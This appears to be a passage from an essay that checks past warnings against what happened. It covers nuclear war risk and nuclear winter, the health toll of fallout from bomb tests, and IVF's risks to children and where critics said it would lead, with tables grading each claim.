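| Yearly chance | Chance of 81 quiet years | Belief after 81 quiet years, starting from one third each | Chance of at least one use in the next 50 years |
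|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44% | 81.5% | 39% |
| 3% | 8% | 15.6% | 78% |
| 5% | 2% | 2.9% | 92% |

The third column shows that someone who had no idea in 1945 which of the three rates was right should now strongly favour 1% a year, which is still a large risk over a lifetime. By the usual 95% standard, the record rules out a constant risk above about 3.6% a year. It does much less to separate 1% from zero, because even at 1% the chance of going this long without a nuclear war is close to even.

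The risk of nuclear war has not been constant. Theodore Sorensen, an adviser to President Kennedy, recalled that Kennedy put the chance of war during the missile crisis at between one in three and even. If the chance of nuclear use was one in three in 1962 and 0.2% in each of the other 80 years, the chance of no use over the whole period would still be about 57%. Eighty-one years without nuclear use are therefore compatible with a high risk in one of those years, and they are weak evidence of how dangerous the next crisis would be.

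Another problem is that historians can only find a past without a war that killed everyone, because such a war would have left no historians. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this leads people to underestimate extinction risks. The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), arguing that survival is evidence of low risk because it was more likely if the risk was low. Either way, the problem concerns only wars that kill nearly everyone, so the record is better evidence about smaller uses, such as a single bomb on a battlefield, than about wars on that scale.

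Recent expert estimates are lower than the rates in the table, partly because they concern a worse event. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 people with strong forecasting records how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median expert answered 5% and the median forecaster 1%. Spread evenly over 20 years, those are about 0.25% and 0.05% a year. The chance of 81 years without such an event would be 82% at the first rate and 96% at the second, so we can't tell from that record which group is right.

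In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar asked 85 security experts for the chance of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world within ten years, and their average answer was 29%. No attack occurred in that period. But an event with a 29% chance should fail to happen 71% of the time, so this result alone doesn't show that the warning was a false alarm.

### Nuclear winter

Seven months after the bishops' letter, Turco, Toon, the astronomer Carl Sagan and two other scientists published a new warning about nuclear war in *Nuclear Winter* (1983). They calculated that smoke from burning cities would block most sunlight for weeks. In wars of several thousand megatons, land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25 °C. Even 100 megatons, a small part of the world's arsenal, could have severe effects if the bombs fell on cities. A larger group including Sagan wrote in a companion paper that human extinction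 "cannot be excluded".

Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds, seasons or the warmth of the oceans. In 1986 Stanley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model that included these, and found that summer temperatures would fall by roughly 10 to 15 °C. That would still ruin harvests but would not freeze whole continents. They judged the apocalyptic version extremely unlikely. In 2007, however, Alan Robock and colleagues used a newer model and found that sunlight would heat the smoke and lift it so high that the cooling could last for years.

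Only a nuclear war could test the whole nuclear winter forecast, but other fires can test parts of it. In January 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might rise high enough to damage harvests in South Asia. Iraqi troops lit hundreds of wells, but the smoke stayed low and the harvests were not affected. In 2017, however, smoke from forest fires in western Canada heated up and rose far into the stratosphere, as the theory requires.

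*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, examined how nuclear explosions could cause fires and smoke, and how these could affect the climate, crops and people. Its committee found large gaps in knowledge about this sequence, including how much of a modern city would burn and how much soot would rise, so the size of this serious danger is still uncertain.

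| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| **Federal Council of Churches, 1945–46** | |
| Other nations will follow the American example | False alarm |
| The bombings were morally indefensible | Value claim |
| **Russell-Einstein Manifesto, 1955** | |
| Any world war will go nuclear | Open: there has been no world war |
| A hydrogen-bomb war may end humanity through radioactive dust | Open, though later research weakens the named cause |
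| Humanity must renounce war or perish | Open: no deadline |
| **Catholic bishops, 1983** | |
| A limited nuclear war would probably not stay limited | Open: nobody has fought one |
| Weapons aimed at missiles may make war more likely | Open |
| Nuclear weapons might be used unless governments change direction | Open: arsenals shrank, but no evidence shows that this prevented a war |
| It is wrong to kill civilians or to intend to | Value claim |
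| Starting a nuclear war is always wrong | Value claim, resting partly on the forecast of escalation |
| **Doomsday Clock, 2026** | |
| The world is closer to catastrophe than ever | Open: no agreed measure |
| **Nuclear winter, 1983 and 1991** | |
| Smoke from a large nuclear war would freeze the continents | Open, though early revisions made the cooling milder |
| Smoke from Kuwait's oil wells might damage Asian harvests | False alarm |

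## Radioactive fallout from bomb tests

People who warned about bomb tests estimated how many people the tests would harm, whereas few who warned of nuclear war gave numbers. Fallout is radioactive material that an explosion throws into the air and that later settles on the ground. Hydrogen bombs, which the United States first tested in 1952, sent fallout into the stratosphere, and it came down around the world for years. The public began to worry after 1 March 1954, when an American test at Bikini Atoll covered a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, in radioactive dust and made its crew ill.

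### The warnings and the replies

The National Academy of Sciences (1956) warned that radiation from any source, even medical X-rays, is harmful to life. Its geneticists argued that radiation alters genes, that nearly all such changes do harm, and that the damage grows in proportion to the total dose. They were concerned about harm to descendants. Their report hardly mentioned cancer, according to *Edward Lewis and Radioactive Fallout*, a history of the debate among biologists (Caron, 2003).

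On 23 April 1957 Radio Oslo broadcast an appeal by Albert Schweitzer, the theologian and Nobel Peace laureate who ran a hospital in Gabon. Wittner's *Blacklisting Schweitzer* quotes him calling every further nuclear explosion "a catastrophe for the human race". He warned of strontium-90, which the body stores in bone because it resembles calcium, and of harm to later generations. He also thought it wrong to harm the whole world's health for the security of a few nations. Radio stations in about 50 countries carried the appeal, but none in the United States did.

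Willard Libby (1957), a chemist on the US Atomic Energy Commission, answered him two days later. He wrote that fallout added 0.7% to 3% to natural radiation, and that the strontium in a child's bones gave about the same extra dose as moving from a beach to the top of a hill a few hundred feet high. He called this a "small controlled risk".

The American chemist Linus Pauling then collected the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists against testing, according to Zagorac's *One World or None*. In a 1958 statement reproduced in Suffolk University's *Dr. Linus Pauling, November 16, 1958* (2009), he estimated that each year of testing would kill about 15,000 people then living, through leukaemia, bone cancer and other diseases.

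Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders* describes a televised debate in February 1958 between Pauling and Edward Teller, a leading designer of the American hydrogen bomb. In a book published that year, Teller and the physicist Albert Latter compared the danger of worldwide fallout to being an ounce overweight or smoking one cigarette every two months. Teller also told President Eisenhower that further tests would lead to "clean" bombs with almost no fallout.

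Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, rejected the idea of a clean bomb. In *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects* (June 1958), he pointed out that any such bomb releases neutrons, which turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. Plants take up the carbon-14, people eat it, and it stays radioactive for thousands of years.

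### How to calculate the number of victims

Sakharov and Pauling estimated the harm by multiplying the dose each person receives by the number of people and the risk per unit of dose. This works only if no dose is completely safe, in which case tiny doses to billions of people can do as much harm as large doses to a few. If there is a safe threshold, doses below it harm nobody, however many people receive them.

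Sakharov calculated the dose from a bomb's carbon-14 by comparing it with natural carbon-14, which cosmic rays make at a known rate and whose radioactivity in living tissue had been measured. To estimate the risk, he started with hereditary diseases, which affected about 2% of babies. He attributed 5% of these cases to natural radiation of about 10 roentgens over a lifetime, which gives 0.02 × 0.05 / 10, or one case per 10,000 people for each roentgen. He tripled this to allow for cancer and other damage.

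The physicist von Hippel repeated the estimate in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (2022), using newer figures from the United Nations and the US National Academies. The table scales both estimates to one megaton and gives doses in sieverts, the modern unit (one sievert is about 100 roentgens).

| Carbon-14 from one megaton | Sakharov, 1958 | Present inputs |
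|---|---|---|
| Dose per person, added up over all generations | 7.5 millionths of a sievert | 5.9 millionths |
| Future world population | 30 billion | 10 billion |
| Dose to the whole population | 225,000 person-sieverts | 59,000 person-sieverts |
| Risk of serious illness per sievert | 3% | 5–20% |
| Victims | About 6,700 | About 3,000–11,800 |

Sakharov overestimated the population's radiation dose from carbon-14 almost fourfold and underestimated the risk per unit of dose by a factor of two to seven, so the errors largely cancelled. He then raised his estimate by half to account for strontium and caesium, which brought it to 10,000 victims per megaton. Governments had exploded about 440 megatons in the atmosphere by 1980. On current estimates of dose and risk, the carbon-14 from all those tests would cause between 1.3 and 5.2 million serious illnesses.

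People will receive about 90% of the carbon-14 dose after 2050, so most of the victims have not been born. Both calculations also leave out the burning of coal and oil, which dilutes carbon-14 with ordinary carbon and lowers the dose. Von Hippel notes that nobody will be able to detect the extra cases among all the others.

### Is there a safe dose?

The Atomic Energy Commission assumed that radiation, like many poisons, does no harm below some threshold. In 1957 the geneticist Edward Lewis of the California Institute of Technology challenged this by comparing leukaemia rates in atomic bomb survivors, patients treated with X-rays for arthritis of the spine, infants treated with X-rays for an enlarged thymus, and radiologists. He found no sign of a threshold and estimated two extra cases a year per million people for each rad (a hundredth of a sievert for this kind of radiation).

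Researchers have since followed about 87,000 atomic bomb survivors for more than five decades. According to a US government study, *Potential Health Consequences from Exposure of the United States Population*, the risk of solid cancers rises in a straight line with dose, with no sign of a threshold. The risk of leukaemia per unit of dose is about half as high at low doses as at high doses. Lewis was therefore right about most cancers, but he probably overstated the leukaemia risk from fallout by assuming a straight line.

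About 80% of the survivors received less than 0.1 sieverts, so the evidence covers fairly low doses. But fallout gave the average American's bone marrow only about 0.002 sieverts, and no study is large enough to measure the risk at that dose directly. The no-threshold assumption is therefore still an extrapolation, though a well-supported one. Critics still reject it, and some want the academy to retract its 1956 report.

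### Why Teller and Pauling could both be right

If the whole body received the same dose as the bone marrow, a cancer risk of 5–20% per sievert gives the average American between a one in 10,000 and a one in 2,500 chance of getting cancer from fallout. About half of such cancers are fatal. If each person who dies loses 15 years of life, the average loss is between about six hours and one day. Smoking a cigarette every two months for fifty years shortens life by about two days, at the common estimate of eleven minutes per cigarette. Teller's comparison therefore slightly overstated the average danger.

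About 160 million people lived in the 48 contiguous states during the tests, according to CancerNetwork. Applying the same risk to all of them gives between 16,000 and 64,000 cancers.

Pauling's estimate that each year of testing would cause 15,000 deaths also holds up. He assumed 30 megatons of tests in a typical year. The UN figures imply that strontium, caesium and the other fission products (the fragments of split atoms) from that much testing give the world a collective dose of about 270,000 person-sieverts. That dose would cause between 7,000 and 27,000 cancer deaths, some of them among people born later.

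The two men disagreed about whether to multiply a small risk by the number of people who bear it. Pauling forecast that a single 50-megaton bomb would cause 400,000 defective or stillborn babies. Time's *The Atom* averaged that number over 6,000 years and got slightly more than one a week. Sakharov argued against making a toll look small in this way. Two world wars, he wrote, had added less than 10% to deaths in the twentieth century, and nobody thought that made war normal. How much weight to give a tiny risk imposed on billions of people is a question of values that cancer studies cannot settle.

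### Inherited damage

Pauling's forecasts about children were less accurate. In 1958 he estimated that carbon-14 from 30 megatons of tests would cause 55,000 children to be born with gross physical or mental defects, as well as 170,000 stillbirths and 425,000 deaths of embryos and newborn babies. The US National Academies now put the risk of hereditary disease in the first generation at 0.3–0.47% per sievert. At that rate the same tests would cause 5,000 to 8,000 cases, though this leaves out later generations, which Pauling counted.

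Even that lower risk estimate comes largely from experiments on animals. Studies of atomic bomb survivors' children have not demonstrated any inherited damage from the radiation, though they could easily have missed a small risk. They do make it unlikely that the academy's geneticists were right in 1956 to consider inherited damage the main danger.

### Strontium and iodine

In 1957 the Federation of American Scientists wrote that scientists usually expected strontium-90 to be the first hazard to become serious far from an explosion. Researchers in St. Louis collected baby teeth from 1959 to 1970 and found much more strontium-90 in the teeth of children born in the early 1960s than in those of children born around 1950. But the average dose to American bone marrow from all fallout was small. Lewis's risk figure implies about 64 extra leukaemia cases a year nationwide, far too few to notice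 when leukaemia was killing more than 10,000 Americans a year.

Iodine-131 received much less attention. Cows that graze on contaminated pasture pass it into their milk, and it collects in the thyroid gland, especially in children. In 1997 the US National Cancer Institute estimated that iodine from the Nevada tests gave Americans an average thyroid dose of 2 rads, ten times the marrow dose from all fallout. A later government estimate of the thyroid dose was half as large. The institute estimated that the Nevada iodine would cause between 11,300 and 212,000 thyroid cancers, with a central estimate of 49,000 (Los Angeles Times, 2003).

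The above-ground tests in Nevada had a combined yield of about one megaton. By Sakharov's estimate, tests of that size would harm about 10,000 people worldwide over thousands of years. Radioactive iodine from the tests may have caused several times that many thyroid cancers in the United States within a lifetime, although most thyroid cancers can be cured.

The evidence on iodine is mixed. After the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, thyroid cancer rose sharply among children in the contaminated areas. But a study of more than 3,000 people exposed as children to iodine from the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State found no excess cases. Reviewers for the National Academies accepted the institute's estimate of the national dose but thought its county figures were too uncertain to show any one person's dose.

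Neither side in the 1950s concentrated on iodine. Sakharov's estimate left it out, though he wrote that including other isotopes would raise the total. Libby's reassurances were about strontium and radiation from outside the body. This mattered in practice because iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so dairies could have eliminated more than nine-tenths of it by turning fresh milk into powder or cheese and storing it for a month. Storage would barely reduce strontium-90, which has a half-life of about 28 years.

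The warnings were thus right for the wrong reasons about thyroid cancer, but that isn't true of fallout cancers as a whole. The Los Angeles Times also reports that iodine probably caused almost all the illness from testing. This looks overstated, because the average marrow dose implies 16,000 to 64,000 other cancers. About half of those would be fatal, so the other isotopes probably killed more Americans than iodine did.

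### What the 1963 ban changed

The 1963 treaty fell short of the test ban that Snow had said was necessary to avoid disaster, but it ended nearly all fallout. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had exploded 409 megatons in the atmosphere by the end of 1962, 264 of them in 1961 and 1962. France and China added only 31 megatons before France stopped atmospheric tests in 1974 and China in 1980.

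Measured exposure also fell, from a peak world average of about 0.11 millisieverts a year from fallout in 1963 to about 0.005 in 2000, according to the UN's radiation committee. Some of that decline would have followed any pause in testing, because fallout settles and decays, but continued testing would have kept replacing it.

Sakharov put the rate of testing in 1958 at 10 to 15 megatons a year. If the three powers had continued at that rate from 1964 to 1980, they would have added 170 to 255 megatons. By current risk estimates, that would cause 600,000 to 3.5 million more illnesses over the coming millennia. Testing at the 1961–62 rate would have caused far more.

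The fallout warnings are a much better case of averted harm than any forecast of nuclear war. The atomic bomb survivors and the children of Chernobyl provide separate evidence that radiation causes cancer, and the French and Chinese tests show what governments did when the treaty did not bind them. The warnings also had some effect on policy. Wittner reports that Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, called Schweitzer's appeal "a body blow to the testing program". In July 1958 Secretary of State Dulles told a British official that public pressure would force the United States to suspend tests, and it suspended them that autumn.

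That pause did not last, and the shock of the Cuban missile crisis also helped bring about the treaty. When the talks stalled over inspections, Sakharov helped by urging Soviet leaders to accept a ban that exempted underground tests.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| **National Academy of Sciences, 1956** | |
| Even small doses of radiation damage heredity | Open: shown in animals but not in people |
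| **Schweitzer, 1957** | |
| Every further test is a catastrophe for the human race | False alarm: more than 300 megatons followed, with no harm on that scale |
| Strontium-90 is a grave danger to health | Open: the estimated harm is small and nobody can count it |
| It is wrong to make the whole world pay for a few nations' security | Value claim |
| **Pauling, 1958** | |
| A year of testing will kill about 15,000 people then living | Borne out by present estimates, though nobody can count the deaths; right for the wrong reasons on thyroid cancer |
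| Carbon-14 from 30 megatons will cause 55,000 serious birth defects | Open, leaning toward false alarm |
| **Sakharov, 1958** | |
| Each megaton will eventually harm about 10,000 people | Open: present inputs agree, but most of the dose is still to come |
| Ending the tests will save hundreds of thousands of lives | Averted |

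## IVF: warnings that the children would be harmed

Like some critics of nuclear testing, the first critics of IVF feared for children not yet conceived. The IVF warnings are easier to check, because doctors can count IVF children and compare them with other children.

In IVF, a doctor usually gives a woman hormones so that several eggs ripen at once, collects the eggs from her ovaries and mixes them with sperm in a dish. The embryos grow in the laboratory for a few days, and the doctor then places one or more in her womb. The British scientist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe developed the method. According to Johnson (2011), in *Robert Edwards*, Edwards first wanted to know how errors in ripening eggs cause conditions such as Down syndrome, and infertility became a higher priority for him only after he met Steptoe in 1968. Their first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born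 on 25 July 1978.

### The case against trying

In November 1971 Leon Kass, a physician and biochemist at the US National Academy of Sciences, published an article on IVF in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, subtitled "Unethical Experiments on the Unborn?" The Congressional Research Service reprinted it in full in *Genetic Engineering* (1972), a report for a House subcommittee. In June 1972 the Methodist theologian Paul Ramsey, who had earlier defended limited nuclear strikes, made a similar case in two articles in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*.

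Kass did not forecast that IVF children would be malformed. He argued that nobody could rule it out. The ethicist LeRoy Walters later set out the reasoning in a survey for the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), a collection of papers for a panel that advised the US health department:

1. Doctors should not try a procedure on people until laboratory work gives them an adequate basis for estimating the risks.
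2. For some grave risks, laboratory work can never give them that basis. Animal experiments can't show, for example, whether handling a human embryo will leave the child intellectually disabled.
3. Doctors should therefore never try IVF.

The second step makes the ban permanent. Other critics, such as the researchers Luigi Mastroianni and Benjamin Brackett, objected only that too little animal research had been done, so more of it could have changed their minds. Ramsey added an argument that no experiment could answer. He thought early attempts would foreseeably produce some damaged children, and that it was wrong to relieve a couple's infertility by such means. The couple could consent for themselves but not for the child.

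The ethicist Joseph Fletcher replied that no researcher can guarantee an absence of harm, and that a rule demanding it would stop all medical research. Edwards argued that experiments in several species had shown that very early embryos are highly resistant to malformation. He said doctors had adopted kidney transplants and the contraceptive pill without waiting for primate studies, and that many infertile couples would lose their chance of a child if doctors waited for such studies now.

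Walters also noted that a child who is never conceived runs no risks but has no life either. If IVF is a couple's only way to have a child, it is hard to say that a disabled IVF child would have been better off never being conceived. Ramsey's objection therefore depends on a moral view about the act itself, and health statistics can't show whether that view is right.

### The Medical Research Council and James Watson

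In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused Edwards and Steptoe's request for long-term funding. Safety was only one of several reasons for the refusal, which Martin Johnson and colleagues reconstructed from the council's archives in 2010. Referees feared fatal abnormalities in the babies and wanted experiments on primates first. They also considered infertility a lower priority than population control, doubted that Cambridge had suitable clinical facilities, and disliked the applicants' appearances in the press.

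Edwards and Steptoe carried on with private money. The council kept its policy until after the first two healthy births, then quickly became a supporter. Two births were very little evidence, because by the test used earlier for nuclear accidents, they rule out only a risk above about 78% per birth.

In 1973 James Watson, who shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, suggested that the doctor delivering an IVF baby should have the right to end its life if it was grossly abnormal, though Walters thought he may have wanted to provoke discussion. Writers often quote him as predicting in 1974 that if doctors transferred an embryo successfully, "all hell will break loose", politically and morally, all over the world.

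The uproar was much smaller than that. A Gallup poll in August 1978 found that 60% of Americans approved of IVF and 28% opposed it. Kass himself wrote that many people had rejoiced at Louise Brown's birth. The Catholic Church objected, and the US government paid for no IVF research for years, but clinics opened in many countries within a decade.

### What Kass changed

Kass wrote about IVF again for the Ethics Advisory Board after Louise Brown's birth. His view was still negative on balance, "though less intensely so", but he no longer thought doctors had to rule out every risk to the child, which he said was impossible. He now thought it was enough if the risks were no greater than those of ordinary conception.

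He gave three reasons. Society lets known carriers of genetic disease have children, so a stricter rule for infertile couples would treat them unequally. The affection of parents who badly wanted a child might make up for a slightly higher risk. The emphasis on bodily harm drew attention away from what he considered the real issues, the effects on parenthood and family descent.

Kass still thought doctors did not know enough to proceed, because few animals had been born after IVF and nobody had systematically looked for defects in them. He opposed federal funding for clinical use until animal studies gave more reassurance. But by adopting the standard of ordinary conception, he had replaced the permanent ban with a position that could be tested by counting defects.

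### How many births would it take?

The statistician James Schlesselman worked out for the board how many births such a test would need. A small rise in birth defects is easy to miss, because a few extra cases look like chance. Suppose a defect normally affects a share *p* of babies and IVF raises that share by *δ*. The number of IVF births needed is then

*n* = (1.96 + 1.28)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *δ*²

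The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real rise. If IVF raised a defect from 3% of babies to 7%, detecting the rise would take 10.5 × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.04², or 191 births. Detecting a rise half as large would take four times as many. The last row below applies his formula to the rise that recent studies suggest.

| Rise in the rate | IVF births needed |
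|---|---|
| One defect, from 3% to 7% | 191 |
| Major malformations by age one, from 8.5% to about 13% | About 500 |
| Chromosome abnormalities at birth, from 0.6% to 1.2% | About 2,000 |
| Birth defects, from 3% to 4.2% | About 2,230 |

These figures support Kass on small risks. Brackett had counted fewer than 200 rabbits, about as many mice and fewer than 50 rats born after IVF. Even if the animals had responded as humans do, researchers who examined every one would probably have missed a rise from 3% to 4.2%. The primate experiments that the Medical Research Council wanted would have missed it too, because nobody would have bred 2,000 IVF monkeys. A few dozen animals would have been enough to reveal a disaster, such as defects in half of all births.

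Schlesselman also gave a reason to expect no disaster. He estimated that 40–50% of embryos that implant naturally have abnormal chromosomes, and that more than 99% of those die before birth. Even if IVF doubled the share of abnormal embryos, it would add only two or three affected babies per 1,000 births. He thought most of the harm would fall on women, through miscarriages and repeated treatment. But he warned that this reasoning would fail if the hormones given to sustain a pregnancy also helped abnormal embryos survive.

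He also saw that researchers could not ethically assign couples to IVF or ordinary conception at random, so they would have to find naturally conceived children whose parents resembled IVF parents. Researchers have struggled to do this ever since.

### What happened to the children

Assisted reproduction has led to more than 13 million births since 1978 (Rhon-Calderon, Hemphill and Bartolomei, 2026, *Epigenetic, environmental, and sex-specific programming of long-term health*). The large majority of the children are healthy, but birth defects are somewhat more common among them than among other children. Clear evidence of this took more than twenty years to appear. In 2002, Michèle Hansen and colleagues reported that 9.0% of 837 IVF infants in Western Australia had a major birth defect by age one, compared with 4.2% of naturally conceived infants.

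Later research suggests a smaller difference. Bhat, Dhyani and colleagues (2025), in *Congenital anomalies observed in children conceived through assisted reproductive technology*, pooled 70 studies and found a risk 1.39 times as high as after natural conception. If 3% of naturally conceived babies have a defect, about 4.2% of IVF babies would, or 12 more in every 1,000. Results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from no rise to a doubling. Studies published before 2015 gave a ratio of 1.35, so there is no sign that better technique has removed the risk.

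Part of the difference comes from the parents. In 2012 Michael Davies and colleagues compared about 6,000 assisted births in South Australia with 300,000 others. Birth defects affected 8.3% of the assisted births and 5.8% of the rest, but couples with a history of infertility were more likely to have an affected child even when they conceived without help. After adjustment for the parents' characteristics, ordinary IVF carried no clear extra risk. The excess was concentrated in children conceived by injecting a single sperm into the egg, a method introduced in the early 1990s, long after Kass wrote. Clinics first used it for men with poor sperm, so the fathers' infertility may explain some of the excess too.

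The largest test of the parents' role concerns early birth. *Perinatal risks associated with infertility and medically assisted reproduction* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 824,639 single babies born in New South Wales between 2009 and 2017, of whom 27,796 were conceived by IVF or sperm injection. It compares those 27,796 with two groups of naturally conceived babies, one with fertile parents and one whose parents had earlier sought tests or treatment for infertility. It weights the groups to match on the parents' ages, smoking, illnesses and other factors.

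| Extra cases per 1,000 assisted babies | Compared with fertile couples | Compared with infertile couples who conceived naturally |
|---|---|---|
| Preterm birth | 25.7 | 9.5 |
| Hospital admission before age two | 24.6 | 10.6 |
| Admission to intensive or special care | 8.4 | None detectable |
| Stillbirth | 1.5 | 0.8, which may be chance |

Nearly two-thirds of the extra preterm births disappeared in the second comparison. Choi and colleagues note that infertile couples who conceive naturally probably have milder problems than those who need IVF, so the treatment may account for even less of the excess than this comparison suggests. The procedure probably still has some effect, which was larger after the transfer of fresh embryos than of frozen ones.

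Handling the embryo also seems to cause some rare disorders of imprinting, the chemical marking that makes certain genes work only from the mother's copy or only from the father's. An embryo resets most of its chemical marks in its first days, while it is in the dish, but the imprints should stay. Rhon-Calderon and colleagues describe how the nutrients and oxygen in the dish can disturb them. For years most clinics kept embryos in air with about 20% oxygen, although the reproductive tract has 2–8%. Many have since changed to 5%.

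One such disorder is Beckwith-Wiedemann syndrome, which causes overgrowth and raises the risk of childhood cancer. In 2004 Jane Halliday and colleagues estimated that it affected about one in 4,000 IVF babies in the Australian state of Victoria, roughly nine times the usual rate, though they had only four IVF cases. At that rate, doctors would need to observe about 12,000 IVF births for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

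The animal research that the critics demanded might have given a hint of this. In the 1970s they complained that few people had tried IVF in animals that usually bear one young at a time, such as cows. When researchers later cultured cattle and sheep embryos, some of the young grew abnormally large and had disturbed imprinting. This finding would have been a useful warning in 1971, although it couldn't have shown how rare the human disorder would be.

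Kass and Ramsey's most specific worry was intellectual disability. In 2013 Sven Sandin and colleagues followed 2.5 million Swedish children, about 31,000 of them conceived by IVF. Intellectual disability was 18% more common after IVF, with 46 new cases a year per 100,000 children compared with 40 among other children. The difference was no longer statistically significant among single babies, which suggests that it was mainly due to twins and triplets.

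### The harm that the warnings missed

Multiple pregnancy has harmed IVF children far more than anything the critics named. Because embryos often fail to implant, clinics began transferring several at once. Transferring several became more dangerous as IVF improved. If each of three embryos has a 10% chance of implanting, about a tenth of the pregnancies will be multiple, but if the chance is 25%, more than a quarter will be.

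In 2000, about 44% of American babies from assisted reproduction were twins and 9% were triplets or more, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. About 57% of American twins and 92% of triplets were born preterm at the time, compared with 10% of single babies. Multiple pregnancies therefore added roughly 280 preterm births per 1,000 IVF babies, more than ten times the excess that Choi and colleagues found among single babies. Preterm birth can cause lasting harm. In 1996 Peter Pharoah and Richard Cooke found that the rate of cerebral palsy per 1,000 surviving children in the Liverpool area was 2.3 for single children, 12.6 for twins and 44.8 for triplets.

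None of the prominent warnings before 1978 seems to have mentioned the danger of multiple births. Walters's survey listed the risks to the woman as ovarian cysts, surgery under anaesthetic, damage to the womb, the hazards of prenatal tests and pregnancy outside the womb, but not twins or triplets. One reason is that Steptoe and Edwards transferred a single embryo, as Kass noted in 1979. The danger was still foreseeable, because fertility drugs had been producing quadruplets and quintuplets since the 1960s, and newspapers had covered them eagerly.

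Doctors and regulators reduced the harm from multiple births by limiting the number of embryos transferred, which required neither a ban nor more animal research. In Britain, the share of IVF births that were multiple fell from about 28% in the 1990s to 6% in 2019, according to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, the country's fertility regulator.

### Was Kass vindicated or refuted?

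Kass's defenders can say he was right about the main point, because nobody knew the risks in 1978, animal experiments of any practical size could not have revealed them, and researchers learned about them by counting affected children. His critics can answer that the feared abnormalities never became common, and that a permanent ban would have prevented millions of births to avoid a modest risk.

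The standard Kass adopted in 1979 is the fairest test, because he chose it himself. On average, IVF fails it slightly. But the risks of ordinary conception vary widely. Schlesselman's tables show chromosome abnormalities in 2.2% of the pregnancies tested in women aged 35 to 39 and 3.4% in women aged 40 or older. That difference is also 12 per 1,000, and nobody proposes forbidding women over 40 to conceive. Some chromosome abnormalities are more serious than a typical birth defect, so if anything the comparison favours IVF.

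Kass was therefore right that doctors could not know the risks in advance, but wrong in 1971 to conclude that they should never begin. Their ignorance was a good reason to start with few births and follow the children carefully. Some questions remain open, because the oldest person born through IVF is only 48 and Rhon-Calderon and colleagues report signs of heart and metabolic problems that may matter more in later life.

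| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| **Kass, 1971, and Ramsey, 1972** | |
| Nobody can learn the risks without trying IVF on children | Borne out for small or rare harms; animal work could have revealed a disaster |
| Handling the embryo may harm the child | Borne out, but the harm is rare or small |
| IVF may cause intellectual disability | Right for the wrong reasons: a slight rise, mostly through multiple births |
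| It is wrong to impose unknown risks on a child who can't consent | Value claim |
| **Medical Research Council referees, 1971** | |
| IVF babies may have fatal abnormalities | False alarm as a common outcome |
| **Watson, 1974** | |
| A successful embryo transfer will cause worldwide uproar | False alarm |
| **Named in no prominent warning** | |
| Multiple pregnancies will cause many early births and disabilities | Missed harm |

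## IVF: warnings about where it would lead

By 1979 Kass worried less about the children's health than about what would follow IVF. He expected that once doctors could fertilise an egg in a dish, people would store embryos, experiment on them, alter their genes and place them in women who were not their genetic mothers. This is a slippery slope argument, in which someone opposes a step that may be harmless in itself because they expect it to lead to worse ones.

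### Two versions of the argument

In the technical version, one step makes the next one possible. IVF, for example, lets doctors test or freeze embryos, which they can't do while the embryos are inside a woman's body.

In the logical version, the reason for accepting one step also justifies the next. Kass thought this version mattered more. He told the Ethics Advisory Board that if it approved IVF to give married couples a child of their own, it could still refuse surrogacy. But if it approved IVF because infertility deserves treatment, it would have no grounds to refuse donated eggs, surrogate mothers or even artificial wombs.

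The technical version fails if the later step proves impossible or arrives by another route. The logical version fails if a society accepts IVF but keeps rejecting the steps that were supposed to follow. Neither version shows that the later steps are bad, which requires a separate argument.

### The steps and when they came

Kass's essay *Making Babies* appeared in the journal The Public Interest in 1972, six years before the first IVF birth. Mars Hill Audio's *On Babies and Words* quotes his view that the separation of reproduction from the human body "will finish with ectogenesis", the growth of a baby entirely in the laboratory. Kass (1979) wrote that the essay had concluded that it would be foolish to acquire and use such powers.

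Two official documents of the 1980s contain fewer real forecasts, because some of the steps they discuss had already happened. Mary Warnock's committee published the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* in July 1984, a few months after the first birth from a frozen embryo. The Vatican's Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith issued its *Instruction on Respect for Human Life in Its Origin*, known as Donum Vitae, in February 1987, after surrogates had begun to carry other couples' embryos. The instruction does include one forecast, a warning that IVF "can lead to a system of radical eugenics".

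The philosopher Peter Singer made the most specific forecast. In a 1985 article, which MIT Technology Review's *Reshaping the Human Species* (2012) revisits, he expected doctors to produce several embryos, examine their genes and implant "the most desirable embryo".

| Step | First human case | Present position |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen embryos | Birth in 1984 | Routine in most countries with IVF |
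| Embryo research | Began with IVF itself | Britain allows it for 14 days after fertilisation; Germany bans it |
| Donated eggs | Birth in 1984 | Routine in many countries; Germany bans it |
| Surrogacy with another woman's egg | Birth in 1986 | Many American states allow payment; Britain allows expenses; France and Italy ban it |
| Choice of sex by embryo testing | Pregnancies in 1990 | Common in American clinics; Britain allows it only to avoid disease |
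| Choice of other traits | Birth in 2020, after scoring for disease risk | A few American companies sell it |
| Growth outside the womb | None beyond 13 days | Scientists have grown mouse embryos for several days and supported premature lambs |
| Cloning | No confirmed birth | Many countries ban it |

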